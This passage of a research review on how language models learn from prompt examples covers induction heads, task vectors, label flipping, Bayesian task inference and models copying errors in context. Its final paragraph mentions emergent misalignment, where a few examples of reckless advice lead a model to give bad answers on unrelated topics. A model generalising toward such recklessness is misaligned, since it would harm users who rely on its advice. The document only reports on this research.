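| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.03 |

Larger models followed flipped labels better because the influence of the examples grew faster than that of word meaning. The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a working gate, so the change does not require a new component. The last column sums the increases in the meaning part from removing each braking head on its own. This total rises with the flipped-label margin, but four models from one family can't establish that the brakes cause the improvement. The researchers predicted that the brakes' overall effect on the margin would grow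 with model size, but it fell slightly between 4 and 8 billion weights.

### Induction heads

Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match a class instead of an exact token. Ordinary induction heads rely on a head in an earlier layer. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, that earlier head records at "Curie" that the previous token was "Marie", and the induction head finds this record when "Marie" appears again.

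*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads that match tokens loosely might account for most in-context learning. In the models studied, the heads formed at the same point in training at which the models became much better at using context. Removing the heads reduced this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. The paper measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, not by few-shot accuracy.

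That choice of measure affected which heads seemed to matter most. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, by removing each kind from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads but sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but sparing the top induction heads seriously reduced accuracy. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models.

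These results don't rule out Gao and Gao's circuit, because Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. A head that matches sentences by meaning could score low on that test. The two kinds of head are also related, since some function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, though none changed in the other direction.

### Task vectors and function vectors

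Hendel, Geva and Globerson found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) that a single vector can replace the examples for tasks that copying can't solve, like the one about Marie Curie. They took the vector above the final arrow of a few-shot prompt, at a middle layer, and patched it into a prompt that had only a new word and an arrow. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept about 80–90% of its few-shot accuracy with the vector, compared with 10–20% without it. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt's examples showed "give the next letter" and the patched vector came from "change to upper case", the model performed the vector's task 77% of the time.

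Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular heads. They patched each head's average output for a task into prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads to make a function vector. Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector seems to call up an operation the model already has, such as finding an opposite, which later layers carry out.

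*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes a simpler view of the vector, treating it as a weighted combination of the examples that acts like one representative example. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) links the vectors to induction by describing heads that perform a symbolic form of induction and whose outputs work as function vectors. The accounts therefore overlap, though they concern different tasks. Gao and Gao's model copies an arbitrary label from the prompt, while a function vector can produce an answer that appears nowhere in it.

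These vectors form only when an answer is due. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights on examples in a question-and-answer format. A vector taken from the colon just before an answer could transfer the task to a new prompt, but vectors from other formatting tokens almost never could. A simple classifier could still identify the task from nearly all of those tokens, so information about the task persists even where it isn't in a transferable form.

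More examples produced better vectors for 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where a vector taken from 32 examples recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy. When an answer had several parts that each needed a different operation, the vector usually worked only for the first part. The method moves one vector at one layer, so it would miss a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

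### Gradient descent inside attention

Another account describes attention as a learning algorithm. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studied in-context linear regression. If a linear model starts with all its coefficients at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the $N$ examples, with step size $\eta$, its prediction for a new input is $\eta/N$ times the degree-three rule from the kernel theory, $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$. Attention without the softmax can compute this rule without changing any of the network's weights, using the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a step size of 0.4, the estimated slope is 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 9.

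When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on regression problems, it matched one gradient step almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one such step is the best this kind of layer can do on linear regression data. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the idea to prompts in which each example has a score, and prove that attention with particular weights can imitate a reinforcement learning update.

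A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that language models have them. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. The model's predictions depended on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not with updates made one example at a time. The paper also found that LLaMA's weight matrices have far fewer near-zero entries than those constructed in the proof. This is weaker evidence, since many different weight settings perform the same gradient step.

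Gao and Gao found nothing in their circuit that resembled a gradient update. But a single gradient step from zero is hard to tell apart from a lookup, because both compute the formula above, a sum of labels weighted by similarity. Repeated steps would look different, because each one must compare the current predictions with the labels and correct the errors. There is good evidence for gradient-like learning in the regression models, but for sentence labels in pretrained models the evidence favours a lookup.

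### Counting patterns in an unknown language

A network may predict well without reconstructing the hidden process that generated its prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used strings generated by random automata, which work much like the hidden Markov models behind GINC. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the test automata did not appear in training. An ideal Bayesian predictor would average over all possible automata, but nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general.

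The trained transformers developed a longer version of induction. In one model, a head looked for earlier places where the last two symbols had occurred together and attended to whatever came next. The researchers then compared a 12-layer transformer's predictions with those of other methods, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

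| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| Pattern counts, reweighted by a small trained network | 0.16 |
| Counts of what followed the last two symbols | 0.21 |
| An algorithm that estimates the automaton | 0.31 |
| The true automaton | 0.36 |

The transformer behaved more like a method that counts short patterns than one that works out the automaton. Its predictions could still be Bayesian, because the comparison covered only the first 100 symbols of each prompt. At that stage, an ideal Bayesian predictor would still be uncertain about the automaton, so its predictions would also differ from the true automaton's.

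### New labels for known classes

Gao and Gao's circuit can act like inference over a small set of latent tasks, namely the possible pairings of classes with labels. None of these studies found a list of candidate tasks with a probability attached to each, but in this circuit each example stores evidence for one pairing, and the readers combine the examples relevant to the new sentence. The classes come from pretraining. The model can learn that "bar" marks a complaint because it already represents the difference between complaints and praise.

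This limits what the lookup can learn. When the label depended on parity, a word's third letter or a rule about digits, the models did not learn the rule no matter how many examples they were given. A simple linear test also could not detect these features at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao inserted a class signal by hand at the label tokens and the final arrow of a parity prompt, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The insertion gave the model the distinction it lacked, so the rise shows only that the rest of the circuit could use it. More examples don't help this circuit learn a class that the model doesn't represent, just as they don't help with a task whose prior probability is zero. This limit need not apply to all in-context learning, since the regression transformers estimated coefficients they had never seen.

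## What do the task description and the examples each contribute?

The prompt about late trains and patient teachers has no task description, so the model can work out the labels only from the examples. Most prompts contain a description too. In the Bayesian account, both are evidence about the same latent task, and taking the logarithm of the odds turns their contributions into a sum. Write $t^*$ for the task the user has in mind, $t$ for a rival, $i$ for the description and $(x_n, y_n)$ for the $n$th demonstration:

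$$\log\frac{p(t^*\mid \text{prompt})}{p(t\mid \text{prompt})} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(t^*)}{p(t)}}_{\text{prior}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(i\mid t^*)}{p(i\mid t)}}_{\text{description}} + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\underbrace{\log\frac{p(x_n,y_n\mid t^*)}{p(x_n,y_n\mid t)}}_{\text{demonstration } n}$$

The query adds one more term of the same kind, which is zero if the query is equally likely under both tasks. As before, the parts of the prompt have to be independent once the task is known.

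Suppose a user wants each country's largest city but writes "Name the main city of each country". The model could also read this as "name the capital". The two tasks have equal priors, so the first term is zero. If people who want capitals are 7.4 times as likely to use this wording as people who want largest cities, the description adds 2 nats for the wrong task. If each demonstration is about twice as likely under the right task, each adds 0.7 nats for that task. Three demonstrations add 2.1 nats, which is enough to outweigh the description.

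Suppose instead that the prompt has no general description, but each demonstration includes misleading wording that adds 0.8 nats of evidence for the wrong task. Each demonstration then shifts the total by 0.1 nats toward the wrong task, so adding more demonstrations makes the right task less likely. The table gives the log-odds of the right task, with its probability in brackets.

| Demonstrations | One misleading description | A new misleading description each time |
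|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 1 | −1.3 (21%) | −0.1 (48%) |
| 2 | −0.6 (35%) | −0.2 (45%) |
| 3 | +0.1 (52%) | −0.3 (43%) |
| 10 | +5.0 (99%) | −1.0 (27%) |

How useful an example is depends on which other tasks it rules out. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out that "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both capitals and largest cities, so they don't help a model choose between the two. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals. In one of their tests, a model saw eight countries paired with sports and had to name the sport for another country. Qwen3-235B-A22B got 60.2% right when the examples were distinctive national sports, and 20.2% when the examples fitted several possible rules. The distinctive examples may also have helped by resembling the test answers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to what they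 showed about the rule.

### Wording that never went with the task

If the description's wording has zero probability under the right task, the description term is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, and no number of demonstrations can make up for it. In Indian English, for example, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers". This wording would have zero probability under the right task for a model whose training text used "revert" only to mean "undo". Tong and colleagues call a description supported if it sometimes accompanied the task in pretraining, and unsupported if it never did, however common its words are elsewhere.

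A transformer receives words as vectors, so one can draw a straight line from the vectors of a supported description to those of an unsupported one and extend the description term smoothly along it. This avoids the infinite value the term would otherwise have for the unsupported description. If the term stays finite along the whole line, the unsupported wording carries a fixed penalty in nats. The finite penalty is an assumption about the model. Training text can't determine its size, because the loss doesn't depend on predictions for prompts with zero probability.

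For supported descriptions and a large enough number of demonstrations $N$, Tong and colleagues prove that

$$\left|M(y\mid \text{prompt}) - p(y\mid x, t^*)\right| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is the probability the model gives to the answer $y$, and $p(y \mid x, t^*)$ is the probability it would have if the task were known. The rate $\alpha$ depends on the rival task hardest to distinguish from the right one. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, each additional demonstration halves the first term. The factor $\beta$ covers everything that does not grow with $N$, such as the prior and a description shared by the whole prompt. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the model's distance from an ideal predictor, and more demonstrations may not reduce it.

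The theorem requires the right task to have a nonzero prior and the demonstrations to be independent draws from it. The KL divergence between any two tasks, measured on a single demonstration, must also be above zero. This last assumption is much weaker than the one Wies and colleagues make, but the theorem does not give the number of demonstrations needed.

What happens with other prompts depends on where the description appears:

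| Placement of the description | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | The first error term shrinks exponentially | It still shrinks exponentially if the cost of the wording is finite |
| The same wording with every demonstration | As above; the copies add no evidence | As above; the prompt pays the cost once |
| New wording with every demonstration | Each wording adds evidence | It shrinks only if evidence from the demonstrations grows faster than the total cost |

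Repetition makes no difference in the second row because the theory treats the copies as one choice of wording. A prompt can also mix the two kinds, for example if a standard template contains occasional typos such as "sentimnet". The predictor then identifies the right task if the total penalty from the typos grows more slowly than the evidence. All the results for unsupported wording describe an ideal predictor extended along the line. Applying them to a real model also requires showing that its predictions stay close to that predictor's, which the theorem does not guarantee.

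To compare constant and varying descriptions, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B-A22B up to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. The answers were always correct sums, but the sign between the numbers differed across three versions. It was always a plus sign in the first, always a multiplication sign in the second, and a random choice of the multiplication, division and subtraction signs for each demonstration in the third. They then measured how much each extra demonstration changed the log-probability of the correct digits for one fixed query.

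With plus signs the changes stayed near zero, and with a constant multiplication sign they started large and faded. With varying signs, large spikes still appeared even with many demonstrations. This fits the theory, but it comes from a single query, and it shows how unstable the predictions were, not how often they were right. The signs are also only a stand-in for unsupported wording, since nobody can check that web text never puts a multiplication sign in front of a sum.

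### Random labels

The theorems do not distinguish between two ways in which a demonstration can help. Each demonstration term splits into evidence from the input and evidence from its pairing with the output:

$$\log\frac{p(x,y\mid t^*)}{p(x,y\mid t)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid t^*)}{p(x\mid t)} + \log\frac{p(y\mid x,t^*)}{p(y\mid x,t)}$$

Mao and colleagues distinguish between selecting a known rule and acquiring a new one, which researchers also call task recognition and task learning. If models only recognise tasks, wrong labels should do little harm as long as the rest of the prompt makes the task clear. A list of film reviews, for example, suggests sentiment classification even without the labels.

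Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by giving demonstrations random labels. They used six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they tested the largest models on only six of them. With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

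Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The demonstrations therefore seemed mainly to show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format them.

These results do not show that the models ignored the pairing, because in a task with two labels about half of the random labels are right by chance. Suppose a learner considers only the usual pairing and the flipped one, starts with a prior that favours the usual pairing by 5 nats, and treats each label as 0.7 nats of evidence for the pairing it matches. With eight right labels and eight wrong ones, the evidence cancels and the probability of the usual pairing stays at 99%, so the learner seems indifferent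 to the labels. With sixteen wrong labels, the log odds fall to −6.2 nats and the same learner gives the usual pairing a probability of only 0.2%.

When Min and colleagues made every label wrong in some tests, GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification but kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers to separate questions don't form a consistent rule, so they probably didn't indicate a different task.

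### Flipped labels

In a 2023 Google study, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues consistently swapped the labels in the demonstrations as their main test. They marked every positive review "negative", for example, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the demonstrations would therefore score below 50%. With 16 demonstrations per class, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, even at 175 billion weights.

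This largely reconciles the two studies, because GPT-3 was the largest model Min and colleagues tested. In the worked example, a model that gained only 0.1 nats from each label would still favour the usual pairing by 3.4 nats after sixteen flipped labels. Larger models may have stronger priors about what "positive" means, but the information they gain from each example seems to increase even more. Gao and Gao's measurements of flipped labels in Qwen3 show the same balance between priors and examples.

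Wei and colleagues say the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale. Their comparison of text-davinci-002 with GPT-3 is weak support, because the two differ in training and the size of text-davinci-002 was not public. The PaLM models are a better comparison because they differ only in size, and their accuracy with flipped labels went as low as 31%. But size alone can't determine when the ability appears. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights followed flipped labels on Gao and Gao's simple sentences, while the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 did not on the Google team's tasks.

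The Google team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the model could no longer rely on their meanings. This reduced accuracy only slightly in large models but much more in small ones. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored close to chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and well above chance with 540 billion. This is learning in the sense that the pairing of "foo" with a class is new, though the class itself may be familiar from pretraining, as it was in Gao and Gao's circuit.

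Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model. With flipped labels, its accuracy never fell below chance. Tuning on tasks with meaningful labels evidently made models better at using examples, but it increased their reliance on what the labels mean even more.

### An override rate that is always zero

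*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), a later study of open models, seems to show that small models can't flip labels at all. Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

The definition guarantees an override rate of zero, because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. If a review is positive, its flipped label is "negative", and no answer can match both. Even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have an override rate of zero.

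The accuracy figures in the same study are more informative. These are the results for SST-2, a set of film reviews, in percent:

| Model | 8 correct labels | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
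| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

The scores exclude answers that were not valid labels, so every remaining error matches the flipped labels. After eight flipped demonstrations, the Llama base model followed them 62.6% of the time, and its accuracy was still falling. Its instruction-tuned version followed them less often, as Flan-PaLM did. Every prompt also described the task as classifying the review as POS or NEG. That description is evidence for the labels' usual meanings, so the demonstrations had to outweigh it as well as the model's prior.

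Small models can thus partly override the meaning of a label, although many still resist the change. When the labels for four news topics were shifted by one place, the tuned Llama model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the shifted labels. The demonstrations disrupted the old mapping far more than they taught the new one. Krishna Kumar also cites Kossen and colleagues, who concluded that evidence in a prompt can't fully overcome the label relationships learned in pretraining. That is compatible with the SST-2 figures, since a strong prior can slow the switch to new labels without preventing it.

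### When every label is the same

Demonstrations can also lead a model to give wrong answers for the intended task. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models with up to 8 billion weights on short descriptions of cats and dogs. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", the models identified at most 12% of the dogs. With balanced labels, they identified 51–86%. For Qwen3-8B, raising the number of "cat" labels from seven to eight lowered accuracy from 42% to zero.

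This failure is easy to explain as inference. Liu accepts that eight identical labels are strong evidence for the task "always answer cat". A single "dog" label contradicts that task, which could explain the sharp change at the eighth label.

Liu argues that a second result does not fit the Bayesian account. The labels in that experiment were a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". According to Liu, varied nonsense matches no coherent task, so under the Bayesian account the models should have returned to the ordinary answer.

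That conclusion depends on which tasks the prior includes. "Answer with one of these made-up words" is also a possible task, and it explains the labels far better than "name the animal" does. If each nonsense label were a thousand times as likely under it, eight labels would provide 55 nats of evidence in its favor. So the result is a problem only for versions of the theory with a narrow list of tasks. The low probability of "dog" is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a related test with four animals, the right word had a probability of 0.2% or less even with no demonstrations, because the model could continue in so many other ways.

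The four-animal test also casts doubt on Liu's broader claim that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers. When the demonstrations included cats, birds and fish but no dogs, Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 35%, and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%. The figures were 56% and 82% when the demonstrations included dogs, so omitting the label made it less probable in both models but did not rule it out.

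Liu also examined the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B by converting their vectors into scores for the next token. After eight "cat" labels, the middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly all the dogs, but the last layers reversed this. Liu takes this as evidence against Bayesian inference, but the Bayesian account concerns the final prediction, and a network could well identify the animal first and then apply the rule "always answer cat".

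The effect of demonstration order is harder to explain with the simple sum, in which order makes no difference. One correct "dog" example placed last, after seven misleading ones, raised accuracy from zero to 100%. The same example placed first had no effect, so the models must have given much more weight to later examples.

### Correct examples that make answers worse

Correctly labelled examples sometimes reduce accuracy, even though they should reinforce the usual mapping from inputs to labels. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) studied models that take images as well as text. With no examples, Qwen2-VL-2B sorted small photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy. One correctly labelled example reduced accuracy to 43%, and 83% of the model's answers repeated that example's label. With 64 examples, accuracy was 38%.

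To measure learning separately, Rostami replaced the category names with arbitrary words, so a model could only learn which word went with which category from the examples. The table compares each model's accuracy without examples to its accuracy with them (16 examples for the Qwen models and 8 for SmolVLM). Guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Model | Usual names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
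| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |

SmolVLM-2B kept most of its accuracy but learned little from the examples. A model that gives stable answers after many examples may not be using them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, showed the opposite combination. With the usual names, its accuracy fell from 88% to 12% after four examples and then partly recovered, while three other commercial models stayed accurate. With arbitrary names, all four models learned, reaching 50–89% accuracy with eight examples. The four examples that hurt Sonnet were correct and covered all four categories, so always giving the same answer would not have fit them, and no sensible prior would explain the drop to 12%.

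However, the evidence for Sonnet's collapse is weak because it comes from one run with 24 to 40 test images. The test with arbitrary names also used a stricter prompt that asked for a single word, so answer format may explain part of the contrast. The evidence for Qwen2-VL-2B is stronger because all its answers were valid category names and the drop appeared across several runs.

Examples helped both Qwen2-VL models on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.29 with 16 examples. Rostami attributes the gain to the examples showing how to set out an answer, as they also seemed to do for GPT-3 on LAMBADA. On VQAv2, which has open-ended answers, the same examples-first approach lowered the smaller model's score from 0.70 to 0.62.

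### Finding a rule, stating it and following it

In the log-odds formula, a nat of evidence has the same effect whether it comes from a description or a demonstration, but a real model may be much better at using one than the other. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) compared three abilities: predicting from examples, stating the rule behind the examples, and following a stated rule. The second is called instruction inference because the model writes its own instruction before it answers.

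In one test, models received five input-output pairs from a linear function. For the function $20x - 13$, these might include (4, 67) and (9, 167), and the model would have to find the output for 15, which is 287. Two pairs fix a straight line, so anyone who knew the function was linear could work out the formula from the five pairs and would gain nothing from being told it. Yet GPT-4-turbo got only 30% right from the pairs, compared with 96% when it was given the formula, so it usually failed to find the answer from the pairs even though they contained enough information.

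Accuracy also improved when the researchers had a model write five candidate formulas, picked the one that scored best on the pairs and told the model to apply it. But for GPT-3.5-turbo, stating the right formula had almost no correlation (0.001) with predicting the right output from the pairs. In a small artificial language, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-2-7B did better with rules they had written themselves than with the correct grammar, even though some of their own rules were wrong.

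Translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, was a harder case. The GPT models identified at most 5 of 18 features of its grammar from example sentences, and the rules they wrote mostly failed to improve their translations. All these models are from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the results show that a model's few-shot accuracy and its ability to explain what it is doing are poor guides to each other.

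A rule that a model states may not come from the examples. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o to write rules for tasks such as spotting truthful hotel reviews or signs of pneumonia in X-rays, and measured how well each rule classified new cases. The best rules averaged 68.56% accuracy when the prompt included 30 labelled examples and 68.62% when it gave only the task description. Examples also gave no clear advantage with two other methods, which revised the rules over several rounds.

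A task description tells the model more about detecting fake hotel reviews than about fitting a linear function. A model that has read about fake hotel reviews can suggest plausible signs of one as soon as it knows the topic. But knowing that a function is linear doesn't reveal its slope, so the model has to work that out from the examples.

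## What does the model infer about the writer of the text?

A prompt is evidence about the writer as well as the task, because a text depends on its writer's knowledge, aims and usual mistakes. For example, a list of capital cities could come from an atlas or from a pupil's homework. If the next country is Australia, the atlas will have "Canberra" next, but the homework may well have "Sydney".

Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that, while predicting the next word, language models sometimes form partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the model's output much as a person's intentions influence what they write.

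Andreas illustrates the claims with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe both sets, even though some of the statements contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. A linear classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each token is one statement and the sets don't overlap, no reader could do much better. Authors who believe both sets will sometimes pick five statements from the same set by chance, so even an ideal reader would misclassify about 1 article in 48. When Andreas started the network from the average state for articles by authors who believe only set A, it produced statements from that set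 89% of the time.

The evidence from real text is less clear. Andreas cites tests with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions, so they must have changed which answers the model favoured. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers with shared features into personas, which help them separate true statements from false ones. However, the Professor Smith prompt also described the aim as answering truthfully, so it worked partly as a task description.

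### Strong and weak chess players

Chess allows a cleaner test because ratings measure a player's skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer with 50 million weights on the moves of 16 million games, without the players' ratings. A linear classifier could use the network's internal state to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

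The trained model won 69.6% of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. When each game began with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like those of weak players, so the model predicted more weak moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the network's internal state raised the win rate to 43.2%, recovering about half of the drop. The rest of the drop may be unrelated to skill, since random moves also create unfamiliar positions, some of them already lost.

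A model that predicts a weak player's moves may still represent what a strong player would notice. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that receives chess players' ratings and predicts their moves. They chose positions where it blundered when given low ratings but found the best move when given high ones. At every rating, classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal state with about 96% accuracy on average. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The layer did learn something new, because it was retrained with the best moves as targets, but it could use only information that the earlier layers already supplied.

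### A whole situation, or no author at all

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a capable model can't predict authors without also predicting their surroundings, which affect what they write. They propose that the model predicts a whole situation, including how text from the world ends up in the training data. They compare that collection process to a camera. A prompt is one observation through the camera, and the model infers which situations could have produced it. On this view, the words "answered by an expert" are evidence only that someone wrote them, since a parody could include them too.

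One objection to both views is that a next-token predictor need not represent an author or a world. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so any computation that produces the right probabilities will do. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model could instead be a loose collection of heuristics, though they find their own view more useful. The transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on random automata predicted well mostly by counting short patterns. The chess and encyclopedia results show that networks can represent a feature of the writer when it helps prediction, but not that they represent a complete person.

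If a model only copies, it should repeat the errors in its prompt, but if it has inferred that the writer is careless, it should also make new ones.

### When the likely answer is wrong

The training loss rewards the likely continuation, whether or not it is correct. Consider a prompt with two wrong sums:

```
36 + 17 = 43
28 + 45 = 63
47 + 38 =
```

Both answers are ten too low because the writer forgot to carry the one. The correct answer to the last sum is 85, but the same mistake would give 75.

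Suppose that there are three kinds of writer. Careful writers make up 95% of the total and get 99% of such sums right. Half of their rare errors are forgotten carries. Careless writers make up 4%, get 70% right, forget the carry 10% of the time and make other mistakes 20% of the time. The remaining 1% never carry. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Sums in the prompt | Careful | Careless | Never carries | Probability that the next answer is right |
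|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 4% | 1% | 97% |
| Two with a forgotten carry | under 1% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Two with other mistakes | 1% | 99% | 0% | 70% |

If the mistakes follow a rule, the best prediction is the wrong answer, 75. If they don't, 85 is still the most likely answer, but a program that samples its output from the predicted probabilities will be wrong 30% of the time. Either way, the predictor is doing what its training rewards, even though the user probably wanted correct sums.

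### Experiments with errors in the prompt

Some imitation of errors is just copying, which doesn't require the model to represent the writer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification examples with consistently wrong labels. Predictions read out from the middle layers were often more accurate than those from the final layer, and some late attention heads copied wrong labels from similar examples. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels, averaged over 14 datasets.

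In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task where copying earlier answers helps less. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The larger this share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion weights, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors. The total changes with each new word, so repeating an old answer would seldom explain the new errors. They fit better with the idea that the model infers a careless writer, although a history full of errors might also make it unclear which total to add to.

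Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text, or that the wrong answers may have affected them less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

But reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reasoning models to solve problems after checking a wrong draft solution. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%. Accuracy fell on most of the benchmarks even when the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24,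 the models' solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were.

Author inference does not easily explain this result. A draft marked as wrong usually comes before a better attempt, and a writer who points out errors is probably careful. It seems more likely that the models reused parts of the nearby text.

The same problem arises in ordinary conversations. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) added wrong answers to conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Models also tended to repeat correct solutions instead of finding alternatives, which can't come from an inference that the writer is careless. For smaller models, reinforcement learning on conversations with deliberate errors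 improved performance in bad contexts by 43–60% compared with the same method without the errors, so training can weaken the tendency to repeat errors.

### From bad advice to unrelated answers

A person who gives reckless financial advice may well be reckless about other things. If a model infers a writer's character, a few examples of bad advice on one topic could change its answers on others. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment". They first found it in fine-tuned models, and Afonin and colleagues later reported it from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

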